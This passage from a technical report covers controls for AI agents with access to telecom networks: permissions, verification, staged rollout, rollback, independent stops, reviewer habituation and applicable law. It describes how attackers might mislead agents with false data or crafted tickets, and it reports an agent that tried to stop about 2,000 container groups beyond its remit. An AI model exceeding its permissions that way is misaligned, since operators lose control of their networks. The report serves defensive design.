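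An operator can temporarily widen read access when a fault appears to cross domains. For example, a coordinating agent could receive two hours of access to the relevant logs from both domains, while its execute permissions stay the same. This preserves much of the benefit, but someone must define what counts as a cross-domain fault. If any ticket that mentions two domains is enough, an attacker can obtain the wider access by writing such a ticket.

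Frequent renewal also makes agents dependent on the service that issues their credentials. If credentials last five minutes and that service fails for half an hour, every agent loses access, perhaps during an outage the agents should be helping to repair. Operators need emergency accounts for engineers to use in such cases, and because these accounts are powerful, they need close protection.

Permissions tend to accumulate because adding one solves an immediate problem, while removing one may break something. For example, an engineer might give an agent access to a second region during a storm, and nobody withdraws it afterward. After two years of such additions, the account may reach most of the network, though no one decided that it should. Automatic expiry prevents this only if people don't renew permissions out of habit. An operator can also compare each agent's permissions with those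 it has used in the past 90 days and remove the rest, except those needed in rare emergencies.

A sequence of permitted actions can still do harm. For example, the routing optimiser in the table starts with 70 gigabits per second on the first path and 20 on the second. An intruder who controls it could move 35 to the second path, leaving 35 and 55, then another 25 fifteen minutes later, leaving 10 and 80. Both moves are within every limit, and no customer loses service. But the second path now carries 89% of the site's traffic, which is what an attacker with equipment on that path would want.

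The 80% ceiling prevents an overload, but it doesn't stop the optimiser from diverting traffic onto the second path. Another rule could keep that path below 60 gigabits per second unless an engineer agrees. This would still have allowed the move in the original example, which left 60 on the first path and 55 on the second. But it would also stop the optimiser from relieving the first path in a larger surge, so the operator has to choose between relieving surges faster and limiting how much traffic can be diverted.

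Harmful sequences are harder to spot when they involve several systems. Suppose an attacker falsifies the fault detector's input measurements so that it reports a failing gateway at another site in the region. The maintenance planner drafts a replacement, an engineer approves it, and the gateway's sessions move to the site with the two paths when the work begins. The extra traffic raises the load on the first path, so the optimiser moves some of it to the second. The attacker has diverted traffic without taking over any of the three accounts. To find such sequences in advance, the operator has to examine what the systems can do together, including how one system's output can trigger another's actions.

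## Checking, approving and reversing changes

Permissions limit which changes an AI system can make, but a permitted change can still be a mistake. Operators can check each change before it takes effect, try it on a small part of the network first, and prepare a way to undo it. No single check catches every fault, so operators need to know which faults each one misses.

### A routing change in 100 regions

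Suppose an operator's network has 100 regions of equal size, each with four routers called West, North, South and East. Customers' traffic enters at West and leaves at East. East also connects to the emergency-call gateway, which passes calls to the emergency services. The two links through North have a weight of 10 each, and the two through South have a weight of 15 each. All traffic goes through North because that path has the lower total weight.

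The northern routers need a software update. An AI agent with propose access drafts a change that raises the weight of the link between North and East from 10 to 50 in every region. The northern path then has a total weight of 60 and the southern path still has 30. West should therefore send everything through South, so engineers can update North without interrupting service.

### Syntax and policy rules

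A syntax check tests whether the routers can read the commands, and would stop a misspelt link name, for example. A policy check then compares the change with the operator's rules, which might require weights between 1 and 100 and an open maintenance ticket for every change. Both checks are quick and always give the same result for the same change, so an operator can apply them even to fast control loops.

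The agent's change passes both checks, but neither shows where the traffic will go. A router may accept a valid command that has an unexpected effect. In the *NetConfArena* tests, a router accepted a second rule and discarded the first without warning.

### Verifying that emergency calls get through

Formal verification can show where traffic will go. The operator first writes invariants, which are statements that must remain true after every change. For example, an invariant might state that emergency calls from every region reach their gateway.

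*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) defines such invariants in terms of paths. Let x be the network's forwarding state, meaning the routing tables and filters in all its routers. Path(x, s, c) is the list of routers that a packet of type c visits, starting at s. The table shows four common invariants, with examples from a mobile network.

| Invariant | Condition | Example |
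|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Path(x, s, c) ends at the destination t, with no drop or loop | Emergency calls reach their gateway |
| Isolation | Packets of type c from s never reach t | Customers' phones cannot reach the N4 interface |
| Waypoint | The path reaches t and passes through w | Roaming partners' messages pass through a firewall |
| Loop freedom | No router appears twice in the path | Packets never circle between two routers |

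Protogeros and colleagues distinguish data-plane verification, which examines forwarding tables, from control-plane verification, which works out which tables a configuration will produce. A proposed change requires control-plane verification because its tables don't exist yet. *Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model* (2025) describes how one such tool, Batfish, derives forwarding behaviour from the routers' configuration files and checks whether packets reach their destinations and whether the network tolerates faults.

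In the example, emergency calls go from West through North to East, and the change would reroute them through South. In 12 of the 100 regions, South has an old filter that drops packets to the gateway's current address. When the gateway moved, engineers updated the northern filters but overlooked these 12, which carried no traffic. The verifier reports all 12 regions as violations. Without it, emergency calls in those regions would have failed while internet access kept working. A verifier that also tested the failure of each router would have found the problem earlier, because a breakdown at North would have sent emergency calls into the same filters.

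A test call follows a few packets from one place, whereas verification covers every possible packet of the chosen type from every starting point. *CB-VER* (2026) applies verification to generated data-centre networks of up to 2,000 routers, where it checks properties such as whether routes from a hijacker are blocked. It also tests the American research network Internet2, which has over 100,000 lines of configuration, ten internal routers and 283 external neighbours. A national operator's core may combine more suppliers and protocols than these networks, which makes an accurate model harder to build.

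Verification proves only that the invariants hold in the model. According to Bilal and colleagues, it doesn't protect against missing or outdated information, a defect in the checker, or equipment that fails to carry out the command. It also covers only the invariants someone wrote. A reachability invariant still holds if packets detour through an attacker's equipment, as long as they arrive, so a sensitive route needs rules about which routers and links it may use. An invariant that limited Cloudflare's Miami router to an approved list of announcements would probably have flagged the nine deletions behind the January 2026 route leak.

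Two changes can also satisfy every invariant and still send some traffic along different paths. In that case, Bilal and colleagues recommend that the agent ask the operator to choose between them instead of picking a default.

A change that is safe once complete can be unsafe while the routers are applying it. Suppose the new weight reaches North first. North's direct link to East now has a weight of 50, while the route back through West and South has a total weight of 10 + 15 + 15 = 40, so North sends packets for East back to West. West is still using the old weights, so it sends the packets back to North. The packets circle between the two routers until West updates.

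The operator can avoid this loop by raising the weight in two steps. At a weight of 25, the northern path has a total weight of 35 for West, so West switches to South while North keeps using its direct link. When the weight then rises to 50, North sends its packets through West, which no longer sends them back. A verifier finds such problems only if it checks the intermediate states as well as the final one.

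### Testing on a digital twin

Once engineers have corrected the filters, the operator can test the change on a digital twin. *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a twin as a sandbox for AI agents. It is a working draft whose contributors include staff of Huawei, China Mobile, Telefónica and China Unicom. The proposed twin models traffic as well as routing, so it can reveal overloads that a reachability check would miss.

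Suppose each path can carry 100 gigabits per second. At 3 a.m., the northern path carries 20 and the southern path 10, so the twin predicts a load of 30 on the southern path after the change. At 8 p.m., the figures are 65 and 40, and the predicted load is 105, which is more than the path can carry. The operator should therefore make the change at night.

A test on a digital twin is valid only for the traffic the operator simulated, and only if the twin matches the real network. An outdated twin may lack a recent repair, and one that doesn't run the routers' actual software may not reproduce that software's bugs. If a compromised gateway sends false load data to both the agent and the twin, the simulation will make the agent's mistaken change look correct.

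Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, point out that a twin can estimate what an action will do, but its estimate alone is not enough to decide whether to allow the action. For example, a twin might correctly predict that diverting traffic through an attacker's link will leave every customer connected, but the operator should still reject the diversion.

Sabin (2026) reports in *America's telecom giants are holding off AI hackers* that T-Mobile already uses AI to predict whether an update to network equipment could cause an outage. Mark Clancy, its head of cybersecurity, says the company now mobilises teams for an urgent software flaw once or twice a month, up from about once a year two years ago. It is installing security fixes even during its holiday freeze on technology changes. Better predictions would be valuable because delaying a fix leaves the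 network exposed, while rushing it may cause an outage.

T-Mobile's tool doesn't need execute access to be useful, but its value depends on its accuracy, and Sabin gives no figures for that. Suppose one update in 200 would cause an outage, and a predictor flags 90% of those updates and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 updates, it would flag about 54, of which only four or five would be dangerous. Engineers who have to investigate about a dozen warnings to find one real problem may start to ignore the warnings.

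### What reviewers approve

An engineer reviewing a change may know something that no model contains, such as that a contractor will be digging near a cable that night. Bilal and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer the exact change, the conditions it depends on, the check results, the plan for a first trial, the triggers for undoing the change, and links to the evidence.

Experiments on office tasks suggest that such information helps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests in email, document and procurement tasks. Each person saw one of four displays and judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. Many of these violations depended on an earlier step. For example, an agent sought approval to send a permitted auditor a harmless-looking file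 that it had built from data the user wanted to keep private.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

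The gap between the last two displays may be due to chance. After statistical adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. Engineers judging their own network would probably do better than these volunteers. But half of the requests were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request are likely to be less alert.

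*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a much larger test of its coding agent, with 1,053 paid testers, in which dangerous requests were rare. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

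Combining human review with the automated check would have helped very little. People caught only six commands that the check allowed, so together they would have stopped 89.6%. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product that includes the check. The testers also had no systems of their own at risk. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

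Reviewers on real software projects also become more lenient with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months.

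Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so better code may justify some of the extra approvals. But the drop in comments suggests that reviewers also examined the code less closely. This matters for telecommunications because a configuration change looks much like a code change, with a list of added and deleted lines.

Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompts showed a command but not its effect. Network engineers would face the same difficulty if a prompt showed "set weight to 50" but not the 12 regions where emergency calls would fail.

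*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the broader problem oversight saturation. Agents work faster than people can review their work, and scrutiny weakens long before a failure reveals it. Reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. Bilal and colleagues suggest regular manual exercises to counter this, but found no study focused mainly on how well people oversee operational agents over long periods.

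### Approval at network speed

Hossain's volunteers took a median of 33 seconds per decision when the screen showed the combined consequence. At that pace, a control loop that acts once a second would need 33 people working continuously to review every action, and one that acts every ten milliseconds would need more than 3,300.

Engineers can therefore control such loops only by setting limits in advance. They can still review a complete plan such as the routing change, which requires one decision for 100 regions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of individual requests, so they evidently give plans more thought. That doesn't prove they catch more of the dangerous ones, because people also reject plans that are just inconvenient.

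*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited, and contrasts a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. If only five are sent, the operator has to decide which actions to include. Reviewers' instincts are an uncertain guide, since people who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or safe agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

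Written criteria can make the selection more consistent. Sharma (2026), in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, proposes software that intercepts each AI decision and grades it by factors such as its scope, the importance of the service and whether the operator can reverse it. Sharma, who works at Ericsson, says no standard mechanism of this kind exists. Bilal and colleagues suggest a simpler score:

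Risk = α × Blast + β × Novelty + γ × (1 − Coverage)

Blast estimates how much of the network the change could affect, Novelty measures how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage measures how well the tests exercise the altered settings. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a novelty of 0.1 and coverage of 0.9, the routing change scores 0.055 if applied in one region and 0.55 if applied in all 100.

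If the operator requires approval for scores above 0.1, an engineer will review the full plan but not a change to one region. An agent could then make 100 separate changes without review, each scoring below the threshold. To prevent this, the software has to score related changes together, as Hossain's final display combined the effects of earlier steps.

### Deployment at 1%, 10% and 100%

After approval, the operator makes the change in one region, then in ten, and finally in all 100. It watches the network after each stage before continuing. Wu and colleagues list the checks operators already perform after a change, including test calls, traffic monitoring and manual inspection of table entries.

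Suppose the change contains a fault that affects every customer it reaches, and each of the first two stages has a 90% chance of catching it. The table compares stages that catch faults independently with stages that share a weakness. In the second case, a fault missed in the first region is always missed in the first ten.

| When the operator catches the fault | Share of network affected | Probability if the stages are independent | Probability if the second stage misses whatever the first missed |
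|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| Second stage | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| After full deployment | 100% | 1% | 10% |

With independent stages, the expected share of the network affected is

0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 100% = 2.8%.

If the second stage always misses what the first missed, it is

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 100% = 10.9%.

Both are far better than changing all 100 regions at once, but the shared weakness makes the expected damage almost four times as large and raises the chance of a nationwide fault from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

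Stages that use the same measurements share weaknesses. If verification had not found the old filters, a randomly chosen first region would have had only a 12% chance of containing one. Even in a region with a filter, if it handled 12 emergency calls a day, a ten-minute trial would have had about an 8% chance of including one, and traffic charts would have looked normal. Choosing regions with different equipment and histories helps a trial reach a faulty filter, and test calls to the gateway remove the need to wait for a real emergency call. At least one stage should last longer, because some faults, such as a slow memory leak, appear only after hours.

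A trial also offers limited protection when the effects of a change cannot be kept local. A false BGP announcement from one region can attract traffic from the whole internet, and a corrupted entry in a national subscriber database affects customers across the country.

### Commits that undo themselves

A faulty change may cut off the connection that engineers would use to correct it. A timed commit solves this by making the router responsible for undoing the change:

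1. The management system sends the new configuration and a time limit.
2. The router saves its old configuration, applies the new one and starts a timer.
3. The management system tests the network and sends a confirmation if the tests succeed.
4. If no confirmation arrives in time, the router restores the old configuration.

NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment, can revert a change that is not confirmed within a time limit. An entry in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) quotes the requirement to revert an unconfirmed change. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* gives a default time limit of 600 seconds, and Nokia gives the same limit for its routers. If the connection used to make the change breaks before then, the router must restore the old configuration immediately, unless the sender marked the commit as persistent.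 Kent, in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, explains that a persistent commit ends only when the timer expires or someone cancels it.

If the AI agent automatically confirms its own changes, the timer protects against a lost connection but not against a bad decision. A separate program should send the confirmation instead, and only after test calls from the region have reached the emergency gateway. Ten minutes is a long time for emergency calls to fail, so the operator might set the limit to one minute for this change.

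Operators can set automatic rollback to respond to measurements as well as the timer, for example by restoring the old weights whenever failed calls exceed a threshold. But an attacker who can falsify those measurements could also trigger a rollback, perhaps to a software version with known security flaws. The monitoring system therefore needs independent measurements, and the operator should remove unsafe versions from the list of versions that a rollback can restore.

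Rollback restores an earlier configuration, but it cannot recover dropped calls or retrieve customer data that an attacker has copied. If a change disconnects a million phones, reversing it may cause them all to register again at once and overload the AMF. Deleted subscriber records must be restored from a backup because they aren't part of a router's configuration.

### When an approval goes out of date

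Suppose an engineer approves the routing change at midnight, to take effect at three in the morning, and an energy-saving system switches off half the capacity of the southern path at two. The path can now carry only 50 gigabits per second. That is still enough for the predicted 30, but if the change were delayed until the morning traffic arrived, the path would be overloaded. The approval depended on conditions that another system later changed, though neither system made an obvious error.

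Belter and Głąbowski propose runtime assurance for such conflicts. Each decision would come with a list of its assumptions, such as the southern path's capacity and load. Software would monitor those assumptions and, if one failed, modify, delay, reject or reverse the change. In the routing example, the operator could do much of this with a final check just before execution.

Checking changes is harder with a neural network or language model, because nobody can simply read its assumptions from its internal workings. Fast control loops also leave little time for this, because any check has to finish before the next action. Operators must also decide in advance which system has priority when two conflict, for example when one is trying to save energy and the other to reduce delay. Belter and Głąbowski offer an initial architecture and a formal model, and conclude that no existing approach provides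 assurance for several kinds of control loop together.

Simplex, an older idea from safety-critical engineering, is easier to apply to a single loop. A complex controller runs the system while a simpler, more predictable one stands by. Independent software monitors the system and switches to the simple controller if the complex one brings the system close to an unsafe state. A routing optimiser's backup could be the ordinary routing protocol with fixed weights.

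The backup must be able to handle network conditions at the time it takes over. Suppose the optimiser has divided 120 gigabits per second equally between two paths that can each carry 100. If the backup's fixed weights send everything through one path, switching to them will lose a sixth of the traffic. The operator could use a fixed equal split instead, or switch to the backup before the total exceeds 100.

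### Rate limits and an independent stop

Staging a change works only if the operator has time to notice a fault before the change spreads. An agent that changes one region a second finishes 100 regions in under two minutes, so an alarm that takes five minutes to appear would come after every region had been changed. With a limit of one region every ten minutes, the fault would have reached only one region when the alarm sounded, but the full deployment would take 16.5 hours. That is acceptable for routine maintenance but may be too slow for an urgent security fix, so the operator needs a faster procedure with closer supervision for emergencies.

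The limit should apply to all AI systems together, because ten agents that each keep to one region every ten minutes can still change a region every minute. The limit should also cap how much one command can affect. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 groups of software containers in its own computing systems before an automated check intervened. A cap of 20 groups per command would have prevented most of the damage even if the check had missed the command.

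When a fault spreads anyway, the operator needs a way to stop the AI system without its cooperation. The operator should be able to block the agent's connection to the program that executes its commands, which works even while the agent's tokens remain valid. Telling the agent to halt is not enough, because the agent may misread the instruction or an attacker may control its server.

The program must then finish or reverse any half-completed change. In the routing example, it could leave the switched regions on South and cancel the remaining switches. Cutting the connection leaves the network running on its last settings, so the operator still needs engineers or a backup controller to respond to new traffic.

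### Access when the network is down

A stop or a manual repair is useless if engineers can't reach the equipment. Many management systems send commands over the network they manage, an arrangement that contributed to a long outage at the Canadian operator Rogers in July 2022. A timed commit may reverse the latest change, but not a fault that began hours earlier.

Operators can build a separate management network that connects directly to the routers' maintenance ports. It needs its own links, preferably leased from another company, and a login system that doesn't depend on the core. Engineers also need phones on another operator's network and offline copies of the repair procedures. Someone must be able to enter the buildings if the electronic door locks rely on the failed network.

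This access is attractive to attackers because it bypasses the normal controls. The operator should keep its credentials away from AI systems and record every use. It should also rehearse a recovery with the main network disconnected, since a backup link may share a cable or a login server with the system it is supposed to replace.

### The audit record

An audit record helps engineers reconstruct what happened. Bilal and colleagues list what this record should include for an AI agent: the version of the policy in force, the evidence the agent retrieved and its source, each tool call with its inputs and result, the proposed and executed changes, and the checks that allowed execution. They also recommend recording approvals, edits, rejections and emergency overrides separately, which would make it easier to spot a reviewer who habitually approves everything.

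The program that executes an agent's commands should write the record of the agent's actions, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which will no longer match if someone alters that earlier entry. The fingerprints cannot reveal events that the program never recorded. The record may show that an agent read a false log entry before making a change, but it cannot prove that the false entry caused the agent's decision.

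### How much of the process researchers have tested

Bilal and colleagues examined whether the safeguards for AI agents grow with the agents' authority. Their survey, with searches up to 28 August 2026, includes 185 works. Of these, 28 directly evaluate language models in network or IT operations, and only 13 of those describe complete operational systems.

| What the system does | Number of systems | Where researchers evaluated it |
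|---|---|---|
| Finds and summarises information | 1 | Production |
| Diagnoses faults with read-only tools | 7 | Production (5), early live prototype (1), controlled tests (1) |
| Drafts changes or executes them within limits | 5 | Operational case (1), controlled tests (4) |

The evidence is much stronger for agents that only read data and help engineers diagnose faults than for agents that execute changes. None of the 13 studies tested the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback, and none included an independent assessment of rollback. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that, in the history of network automation, better monitoring and planning did not by themselves establish when a system could be trusted to change the network.

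The survey doesn't show that agents with execute access usually fail. Companies may run successful systems without publishing details, and Deutsche Telekom's agents already adjust radio sites. Operators of conventional networks have also long used verification, staged deployment and rollback. The survey team did not have two people screen each work independently, so it may have misclassified some, but such errors are unlikely to hide many complete tests.

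An operator could run part of the missing test in a simulated network. Bilal and colleagues describe an example with 40 trial deployments, half of them containing a planted fault. If rollback starts in 18 of the 20 faulty deployments and 2 of the 20 healthy ones, it catches 90% of faults and interrupts 10% of good changes. But with only 20 faulty trials, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. At 68%, the expected share of the network affected in the three-stage deployment would be 13.1% instead of 2.8%, even if the stages were independent.

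## Legal duties and industry standards

An operator can skip good engineering practices such as verification, staged deployment and rollback unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. No rule in the EU, the UK or the US appears to require a licence or a set test before an operator gives an AI system execute access to its core network. Instead, operators have general duties to keep networks secure and communications confidential, which make them answerable for what the system does. The EU's AI Act will add specific duties for some systems from December 2027, though probably not for most of those that optimise or repair networks.

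### When the AI Act treats a system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and protect it against attacks such as data poisoning. The deployer, here the telecom operator, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Either company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these requirements.

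The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would apply this high-risk category only to operators that a member state has designated as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Operators do not have to tell suppliers whether they have been designated, so a supplier may not know if its product will count as high-risk in a customer's network. The Commission suggests that an operator can require compliance in the contract.

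The system must also be a safety component, which the Commission interprets narrowly as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could injure people or damage property. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre qualifies, but systems that manage trouble tickets, predict network load or optimise the network do not. Systems used only for cybersecurity are excluded, so the loop that disconnects suspected bots would probably not be subject to these duties, even though its mistakes cut off customers.

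On this reading, a network traffic optimiser is not high-risk, whether it recommends routes or programs the routers itself. The Commission does make this distinction for roads, where it classifies a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes. It gives no reason for treating telecom networks differently.

The law's wording allows a stricter reading. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure would endanger them. An explanatory recital excludes systems that only optimise performance from the first part of this definition, but the second part applies regardless of purpose. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on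 the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, makes this point about AI in regulated products, where a component whose malfunction could hurt someone may qualify whatever its provider intended.

The routing change in the earlier example would have blocked emergency calls in 12 regions, which clearly endangers people. However, the Commission distinguishes loss of service from physical harm. The original Act also describes safety components of critical infrastructure as parts that the infrastructure can function without, which fits a fire alarm better than a routing controller. An ordinary traffic optimiser is therefore probably not high-risk, but this is less certain for a system that an operator relies on to keep emergency calls connected.

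According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, consultation on the draft was due to run until 23 July 2026, before formal adoption. Even the final guidelines would not settle the question, because they are not legally binding.

ADVANT Nctm notes that a general clause excluding high-risk uses does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the supplier's own examples promote those uses, and that human oversight does not by itself change the classification. An operator that gives a supplier's ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk can also become the provider and take on the provider's heavier duties.

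### The date now in force

The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. By October, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. A system that complies with a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

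A supplier that lawfully put one unit of a system into service before the cut-off date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) gives the cut-off as 2 December 2027, while ADVANT Nctm gives 2 August 2026. Both law firms wrote before the final text appeared, so suppliers relying on this exemption should check the amended Article 111.

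The exemption suits equipment that stays the same for years. An AI agent may receive a new language model every few months, and it is unclear whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change. An operator that assumes it doesn't could be running a non-compliant system after a routine update.

The AI Act already requires every operator that uses AI, whatever the risk class, to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Since the July amendment, the operator does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

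### EU security and privacy law

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, covers operators of public networks whether or not they use AI. They must manage security risks, including those from suppliers, in proportion to the possible harm, and control who can access their systems. Senior management must approve these measures and can be liable for failures. For the largest operators, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

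Under NIS2, an operator that gave an AI agent unrestricted execute access and then suffered an outage would have trouble showing that it had managed the risk properly, even though NIS2 does not mention least privilege for AI agents or a rollback test. Because NIS2 is a directive, the details depend on each country's law.

The amended AI Act does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the ePrivacy Directive. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, which would normally include large-scale tracking of phones. The ePrivacy Directive holds telecom operators to stricter rules than most companies. Operators must erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to carry a communication, with exceptions for purposes such as billing. Only people working on a few listed tasks, including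 traffic management and customer enquiries, may handle the data, and only as far as those tasks require.

Network repair by an AI agent can fit within those tasks. Storing every customer's movements in case an agent later finds them useful is much harder to justify. Limiting the agent to the narrow set of fields for the complaint about dropped calls is therefore close to a legal requirement in the EU.

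### The UK's telecoms security duties

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires UK operators to identify and reduce the risk of security compromises and to prepare for them. It defines a compromise to include anything that impairs a network's availability or performance. An outage caused by an AI agent's mistake can therefore fall under the Act even if nobody attacked the network. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine an operator up to 10% of its relevant turnover.

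Regulations from 2022 add detailed, legally binding requirements on network design, access, monitoring, suppliers and recovery. A code of practice, first issued in December 2022, sets out technical measures for large and medium-sized operators. Operators can depart from the code, but Ofcom can require them to explain why, and both Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant.

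The code's limits on administrators resemble those this report describes for agents. Under the code, privileged access should be temporary and tied to a ticket with a specific purpose, and administrators should not be able to grant it to themselves. The operator should also control the permissions of outside companies that administer its network. The code was written for human administrators and conventional software, so an operator has to work out how some measures apply to an agent. For example, requiring a ticket offers little protection if the agent can open one itself.

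### The United States after the November 2025 reversal

In the US, duties differ by type of failure. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has long required telephone operators to report large outages. An outage must usually be reported if it lasts at least 30 minutes and affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (the number of affected users multiplied by the duration in minutes), which is equivalent to 30,000 users losing service for 30 minutes. The FCC began to review these rules in 2025. The rules concern voice service more than internet access, so an AI agent that disables only mobile data might not trigger a report.

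Section 222 of the Communications Act requires operators to protect customer data, including the location of calls. In 2024 the FCC fined the largest mobile operators a total of nearly $200 million for selling access to location data to intermediaries, which passed it on without valid consent from customers. The operators challenged the fines in court. The FCC argued that an operator remains responsible when another company misuses data the operator supplied. By that reasoning, an operator would also be responsible if the supplier of an AI agent misused data the operator gave it.

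The FCC widened its breach-reporting rules in 2023 to include accidental disclosures, and a federal appeals court upheld the change in August 2025. The new provisions required approval from the White House budget office to take effect, so operators need to check which version applies.

The largest recent change concerns interception systems. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon intrusions, the FCC declared that the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires operators to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. Under the ruling, operators could breach that duty by neglecting basic security practices, even without detailed rules. The FCC (2025) rescinded the ruling in November, calling it unlawful and ineffective. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (GAO, 2026), a July decision by Congress's audit office,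 described the November order as establishing the FCC's revised interpretation of the law.

CALEA allows interception inside an operator's switching premises to start only with lawful authority and the active involvement of one of the operator's officers or employees. An operator therefore could not lawfully let an AI agent activate a wiretap on its own. In November 2025, the FCC stopped reading this rule as a general duty to keep intruders out of the network.

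### What standards require and test

Standards can turn a general duty into requirements an engineer can check, but not every standards document is mandatory. 3GPP uses "shall" only for mandatory requirements and never in technical reports, which study problems and are not binding. Even a mandatory requirement binds an operator only if a law, licence or contract refers to it.

An annex to 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System* requires functions that collect data for analytics through a central coordination function to first obtain an access token from the Network Repository Function (NRF). A 3GPP draft amendment labels the annex normative, so a product must follow it to comply with the specification. An auditor can test this by sending a request without a valid token and checking that the receiving function refuses it.

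3GPP also has a security test specification for NWDAF, available as ETSI's *5G; 5G Security Assurance Specification (SCAS); Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF)* (2024). This Release 18 version has one test written specifically for NWDAF, in which the tester creates an account, retrieves analytics results, and checks that they do not reveal a subscriber's permanent identifier. The specification also calls for sending malformed or unexpected input to NWDAF's interface to see whether the software withstands it. Otherwise, it relies on 3GPP's general catalogue of tests for network products.

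An NWDAF could pass all of these tests and still be easy to mislead. None of the tests specific to NWDAF feeds the model false measurements, measures how often it wrongly labels a phone as infected, or checks what other functions do with its predictions. The privacy test would also pass results that list a month of locations under a random label, even though those locations can identify a person.

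Some of the missing subjects appear in 3GPP's studies. 3GPP (2023) reached conclusions on protecting stored and shared models, and a 3GPP (2024) draft examined how the function that locates phones could prove that it is authorized to retrieve a trained model from NWDAF. Citing such a study shows that a supplier knows about a problem, but it is not evidence that the supplier's product passed a test.

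ETSI's baseline for AI security, the European standard EN 304 223, applies to AI systems in any industry. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal and address threats such as poisoned data and prompt injection. The standard is a useful procurement checklist because many of its provisions require evidence that a buyer can ask for, such as records of where training data came from. But it is voluntary, and it does not address dangers specific to a core network, such as a route leak or a false PFCP message. Following it also creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the only harmonised standard that had appeared by October 2026 was a different one.

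The O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications for radio networks with open interfaces, has security requirements and tests for its components and has studied threats to machine learning. This work could help secure AI agents that adjust radio sites, but does not cover the core network. TM Forum publishes interfaces through which one system can give another a goal, and certifies products that implement them correctly, but a certified product can still accept a harmful goal.

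Standards work on AI agents is the least finished. *Agentic AI in Telecom*, published by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes a threat-modelling playbook and a common architecture for telecom agents as still in development. One aim is a marketplace where operators could use agents from different suppliers. The NGMN Alliance's requirements are more detailed, but they too are recommendations. An operator that wants to give an agent execute access today therefore has to write its own acceptance test. Ideally, the test would include false data, deceptive text and a failed change that the system must reverse.

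### One failure, several reports

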